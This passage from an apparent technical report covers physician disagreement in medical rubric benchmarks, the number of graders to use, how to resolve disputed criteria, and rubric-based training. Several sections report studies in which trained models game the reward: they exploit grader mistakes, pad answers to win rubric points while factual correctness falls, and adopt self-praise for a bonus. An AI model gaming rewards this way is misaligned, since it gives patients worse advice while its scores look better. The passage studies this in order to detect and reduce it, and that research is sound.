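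Better records can solve some of these problems. Zhao and colleagues drew on about 40,000 guidelines, textbooks and other documents for their benchmark based on laboratory reports. Each medical claim has a record that gives, where applicable, the source document's version and year, the region and patients it applies to, and the certainty of the evidence. When a guideline changes, the benchmark's maintainers can look up every criterion that depends on the old version, and a team in another country can see which criteria need a local source. They would still have to ask physicians about patients whom no guideline covers.

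## Deciding how many physicians to ask and what to do with a disputed criterion

A team with a fixed amount of physicians' time can collect more opinions on each judgment, grade more conversations, or fix its criteria. More opinions help when disagreement is random, but they don't correct a criterion that is wrong.

### How many physicians per judgment

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable the average of several raters will be from the reliability of one. If a single physician's reliability is $\rho$, the average of $k$ physicians has a reliability of

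$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{\rho_k(1-\rho)}{\rho(1-\rho_k)}$$

The "average" here is the share of the panel that answers "met". A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variation in those shares comes from real differences between the items, and that the shares from two such panels would correlate at about 0.8.

Kappa can stand in for $\rho$ when the raters have similar "met" rates. It is about 0.37 for HealthBench's consensus criteria and 0.51 for the Japanese case-specific ones. To reach 0.8, HealthBench would need

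$$k = \frac{0.8 \times 0.63}{0.37 \times 0.2} \approx 6.8$$

or seven physicians. The Japanese benchmark would need 3.8, or four.

| Physicians per judgment | Reliability, starting from 0.37 | Reliability, starting from 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

*RAR^2* (2026), a Tencent method for training models with rubrics, applies the same formula to repeated verdicts from one model grader. It assumes that the verdicts on a response are interchangeable and independent. For physicians, this means that all are equally reliable and none sees another's answer.

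The starting reliability also has to fit the purpose. HealthBench's 0.37 pools 34 criteria, so it partly reflects that some criteria are easier to meet than others, which doesn't help anyone who wants to know which responses meet one particular criterion. Within a criterion, the variance breakdown given earlier attributes 0.042 to differences between responses and 0.110 to disagreement. The reliability is then 0.042/0.152, or about 0.28, and the number of physicians needed rises to eleven.

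Asking more physicians reduces random error but doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. Suppose 70% of physicians still believe the outdated advice that a mild sprain needs two weeks of rest. One physician chosen at random will be wrong 70% of the time, but the majority of a random panel of seven will be wrong 87% of the time. A larger panel reflects the profession's prevailing opinion more reliably, even when that opinion is out of date.

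The formula is also little use for endorsement, because reviewers approve nearly everything and kappa can be close to zero. The number of reviewers needed depends instead on how many faults each one notices. If each notices 20% of them independently, it takes eleven reviewers to catch 90%. If each also objects to 5% of sound criteria, the eleven together will flag 43% of the sound criteria. Asking more specific questions is probably cheaper than hiring more reviewers.

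### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a team has 1,000 met/not-met judgments to settle and can pay for 3,000 answers, enough to ask three physicians about each judgment. It can get the same majority verdicts by asking two physicians about each judgment and a third only when the first two disagree, because a third vote can't overturn two that match. At HealthBench's rate, the first two would disagree on about 225 judgments, so the team would need about 2,225 answers and have about 775 left.

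Two more votes on each split would use 450 of those. If every physician is right 87% of the time, as in the earlier example, two physicians who agree are wrong on about 2% of items, but a single tie-breaker is wrong on 13% of splits. With three extra votes instead of one, that falls to about 5%.

The team can use the last 325 answers to recheck matching judgments on heavily weighted criteria. In the ankle rubric, one verdict on the seven-point criterion moves the score by 7/16, or 0.44. A third physician who disagrees with two matching judgments can't change the majority but can trigger a discussion. The team should choose some of the 325 at random, because two physicians can match by making the same mistake.

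The team should always ask a second physician, because Borgohain and Mariathas could barely predict which cases physicians would disagree on. It should calculate its agreement figure from the first two answers alone, because later answers mostly concern items already known to be difficult.

### One reply or a whole benchmark

A benchmark that only publishes averages usually doesn't need seven physicians per judgment. In the Japanese study, two physicians' scores differed by 0.235 on average. If those differences roughly follow a bell curve, one physician's score for one response has a margin of error of about ±0.41. If a different physician grades each of 79 conversations, the margin of error for the average is about ±0.05, and with 5,000 conversations it is below ±0.01.

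Four physicians grading one reply would still leave a margin of ±0.20, which is large if the score decides whether the reply is safe to send. A team that wants to rank models should normally have each of the four physicians grade a different conversation instead. Their random errors cancel equally well either way, and using more conversations makes the ranking depend less on which ones the team happened to choose. Neither plan corrects a faulty criterion that recurs throughout the benchmark.

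### Working through a disputed criterion

Each physician should first write down the reason for their answer, because a disagreement about whether a criterion is medically correct needs a different remedy from a disagreement about how to read the reply. The team can then go through the following steps in order and stop when the dispute is settled.

1. Supply missing context. Adding "I don't take any medicines" to the man's message would settle whether a reply has to ask about blood thinners. The team shouldn't do this if the conversation is meant to test whether the chatbot asks.
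2. Replace vague wording. "Advises appropriately on when to have the ankle examined" becomes "advises an examination if the user cannot take four steps".
3. Split a bundled requirement. One physician wants questions about ulcers and blood thinners but sees no reason to ask a healthy footballer about his kidneys. With three separate criteria, the panel can keep two and discuss the third.
4. Consult a guideline. Current advice on early movement settles the dispute over two weeks of complete rest.
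5. Restrict the criterion to a setting. A physician in a city wants the reply to recommend a same-day X-ray, and a colleague whose patients live four hours from a hospital objects. The criterion can apply only where the conversation places the user near a hospital.
6. Keep both views. Five physicians divide three to two over whether suggesting ibuprofen in the first two days deserves a 5-point penalty, and no guideline decides it. The rubric can record the vote and deduct 3 points, or the team can publish a score under each view.
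7. Drop it. After two rewrites, nobody can say what "sounds suitably reassuring" requires.

Gumus reworded the refusal penalty that a grader had applied to empty answers. The penalty now requires an explicit refusal in the text, and after the change an empty answer met none of the 745 active criteria.

The case for splitting compound criteria is strongest when a model does the grading. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined 53,447 cases where a grader credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In 36% of them, the response had met only part of a compound requirement. However, *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) recommends stopping at the smallest *meaningful* unit, because criteria broken down further stop tracking the quality of the response. Splitting a good criterion into "mentions four steps" and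 "mentions an examination", for example, would make it worse.

Borgohain and Mariathas cite annotation research arguing that evaluations should model disagreement instead of forcing a consensus, which supports recording a divided vote. The drawback of a 3-point deduction is that no physician on the panel thinks it is right. Reporting two separate scores is more honest if the choice affects which model ranks first.

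It is worth checking whether a disputed criterion changes the results before spending hours on it. When Gumus had a second model grade the same answers, the two graders agreed on 94% of decisions in the main test. Most of their disagreement concerned one penalty, for citing an irrelevant source, and that penalty changed the ranking of the AI agents. A dispute that affects the ranking deserves a meeting, but one over the exact number of points may not, at least for training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that including the weights made very little difference to the trained model's HealthBench score.

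Dropping disputed criteria is the last option because it would remove some kinds of tests more than others. Physicians disagree most often about whether a reply sought missing context, so a team that deleted every disputed criterion would lose many of its tests of that skill. *RAR^2* removes unreliable criteria automatically but lets users protect some from removal.

### Yes/no criteria in RubricsTree

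Results for RubricsTree, Google's system for grading AI health assistants, may seem to support rewriting every criterion as narrow yes/no questions. Zhang and colleagues compared it with an earlier system that scores replies on broad principles. RubricsTree agreed more closely with a panel of six experts, with a kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.431 for the earlier system. For overall scores, the intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, was 0.876, compared with 0.291. The improvement in kappa was largest for action plans (0.364 to 0.806) and smallest for questions about symptoms (0.540 to 0.724).

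The two systems differed in much more than the answer format. A nine-member panel had developed more than 100 new criteria after reviewing about 4,000 real queries. A language model selects the criteria that apply to each query, and the weights divide equally at each branch of a tree of topics. Any of these changes could have improved agreement, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

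The kappa is also limited as evidence about physicians because only one of the six experts was a physician. The other five were health specialists. Zhang and colleagues describe the panel as "mostly disjoint" from the group that wrote the criteria, and anyone who belonged to both would tend to agree with the system. The figures also measure agreement between a grading system and experts, not between two physicians.

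In another test, which didn't depend on the panel, the researchers gave the health assistant false readings, such as invented blood pressures, and checked whether its score fell. RubricsTree lowered the score in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of question, while the older system did so in 49% to 58%. This is good evidence that the new system is better as a whole. Crediting the yes/no format would require asking the same experts the same questions both as scales and as yes/no items.

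### Why training is different

In the usual form of rubric training, a model writes several replies to one question, a grader scores them, and training makes the replies that scored above the group's average more likely. A criterion affects this comparison only if some replies meet it and others don't.

Random grading errors weaken the comparison without reversing it. Suppose a grader wrongly credits a share $f$ of the replies that fail a criterion and wrongly refuses a share $m$ of those that meet it. The expected gain from meeting a criterion worth $w$ points is then

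$$w(1 - f - m)$$

as follows from the model of reward errors in Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies. If both error rates are 15%, a five-point criterion is worth 3.5 points on average. The model still learns to meet it, only more slowly. With a wrong criterion, a more accurate grader makes matters worse, because it pays the full 5 points for the bad advice every time.

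A rubric might have twelve criteria worth 5 points each, of which eleven are sound and the twelfth rewards two weeks of complete rest. In a test, the bad criterion accounts for 5 of the 60 points, or 8%. In training, its effect depends on how many points the model could still gain.

| Sound criteria already met | Points left in sound criteria | Points left in the wrong one | Wrong criterion's share |
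|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 5 | 8% |
| 5 | 30 | 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 11 | 0 | 5 | 100% |

A model that reliably meets all eleven sound criteria scores 55/60, or 0.92, and can raise its score only by telling people to stay off their feet. A weaker model can first gain points by learning to meet more of the sound criteria. This is an argument about incentives, not an experimental result, and it assumes that all twelve criteria are equally easy to learn.

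Experiments support part of it. A model can't exploit a faulty reward if it can't produce the output that earns it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a small model followed a rigid format only 66% of the time when asked. When they rewarded that format, the model adopted it more slowly than easier features. But larger models don't always exploit faulty rewards more. Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak grader to train models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and all three exploited its mistakes to a similar degree.

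### Experiments with faulty rewards

The cleanest comparison of random and consistent errors comes from arithmetic, where the right answer is known. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted the reward. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. Rewarding any answer containing the word "python" destroyed learning, with accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under correct rewards, according to Gupta and Joshi. The model had begun writing imitation computer code with made-up results. Rewarding "Certainly" did less damage because the model could say it and still do the arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

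The number of errors at the start didn't predict the harm. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting answers slightly above or below the right number, and then only those on one side of it. The one-sided rule accepted fewer wrong answers, but training with it went worse, apparently because it consistently pushed the model in one direction. They haven't tested rubric rewards, so the parallel with medical grading is an inference.

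Wang, Hao and colleagues came closer to a medical test by training a model on HealthBench with an added bonus for an irrelevant feature, without changing the rubric. The untrained model scored 42.8, and training without the bonus raised this to 47.4. The score was 44.4 with a bonus for certain words, 43.2 with one for blessing phrases, and 36.1 with one for praising its own answer. The model never learned to exploit a fourth bonus, for a particular format.

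The bonus was 0.5, and the researchers counted an ordinary score above 0.5 as success, so the bonus was a far stronger incentive than one criterion among twelve would be. The sizes of these losses are therefore a poor guide to the ankle example. The timing may be more relevant, because the model picked up a rewarded feature earlier when that feature already tended to occur in good replies. This suggests that a plausible medical error could spread faster than an absurd one.

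Negating a rubric is much worse than leaving parts of it out. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which negated rubrics cut scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete ones caused a gradual decline.

### Better rubric scores, worse replies

Training can also go wrong when no individual criterion is faulty. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with a strong grader, then had three leading models compare its replies with those of the untrained model. These judges chose the trained model's replies on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but chose the untrained model's replies on 78.4% when not given it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

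Those changes were measured, although the judges were models rather than physicians and each setup had only one training run. The explanation for them is more tentative. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add material without checking it, because about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. *Rubrics as Rewards* found that criteria for pitfalls made little difference in training, which is some evidence against this explanation. But that experiment measured success with HealthBench rubrics, which Farrow and colleagues showed often give an answer the same score after someone inserts a clinical error.

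*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a different explanation by changing how the points add up. Ordinary rubric training raised a small model's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

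The likely reason is that minor points can make up for a major omission. In the untrained model's answers, naming an extra medical item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. The researchers then grouped the criteria without rewording them, so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. This recovered about a third of the loss on the consensus criteria, whereas shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. Because only the grouping changed, this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

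The result complicates the advice to split bundled criteria. A team can still have physicians judge each part separately, which makes disagreements easier to find, and then give the training reward only when a reply meets several parts together. If the question is about a child with a fever, for example, a reply could earn points for advice on fluids only if it also states clearly when to seek urgent care.

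### Remedies during training

*RAR^2* deals with unstable grading by having a model judge each reply several times. It drops a criterion from the reward if the differences between replies are probably smaller than the remaining noise in the grader's verdicts. More than 40% of the criterion signals in HealthBench training were unstable. Averaging the repeated verdicts and keeping every criterion gave a small model a test score of 46.2 and a larger one 69.7. Dropping the unreliable criteria raised these scores to 49.7 and 74.3.

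Making the grader always choose its most probable next word didn't work as well. Its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) takes a simpler approach and leaves out about 30% to 50% of the criteria at random during training. This made the model exploit the grader less, with no measurable loss in performance on the kind of task it trained on. It is presumably harder for a model to rely on one easily met criterion when that criterion is often missing.

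Neither method can detect a medically wrong criterion. *RAR^2* would probably keep the criterion that rewards two weeks of rest, because graders can apply it consistently and some replies meet it while others don't. Physicians are more likely to catch the error if they periodically read the highest-scoring replies during training, without seeing the rubric, and say which ones they would give a patient.
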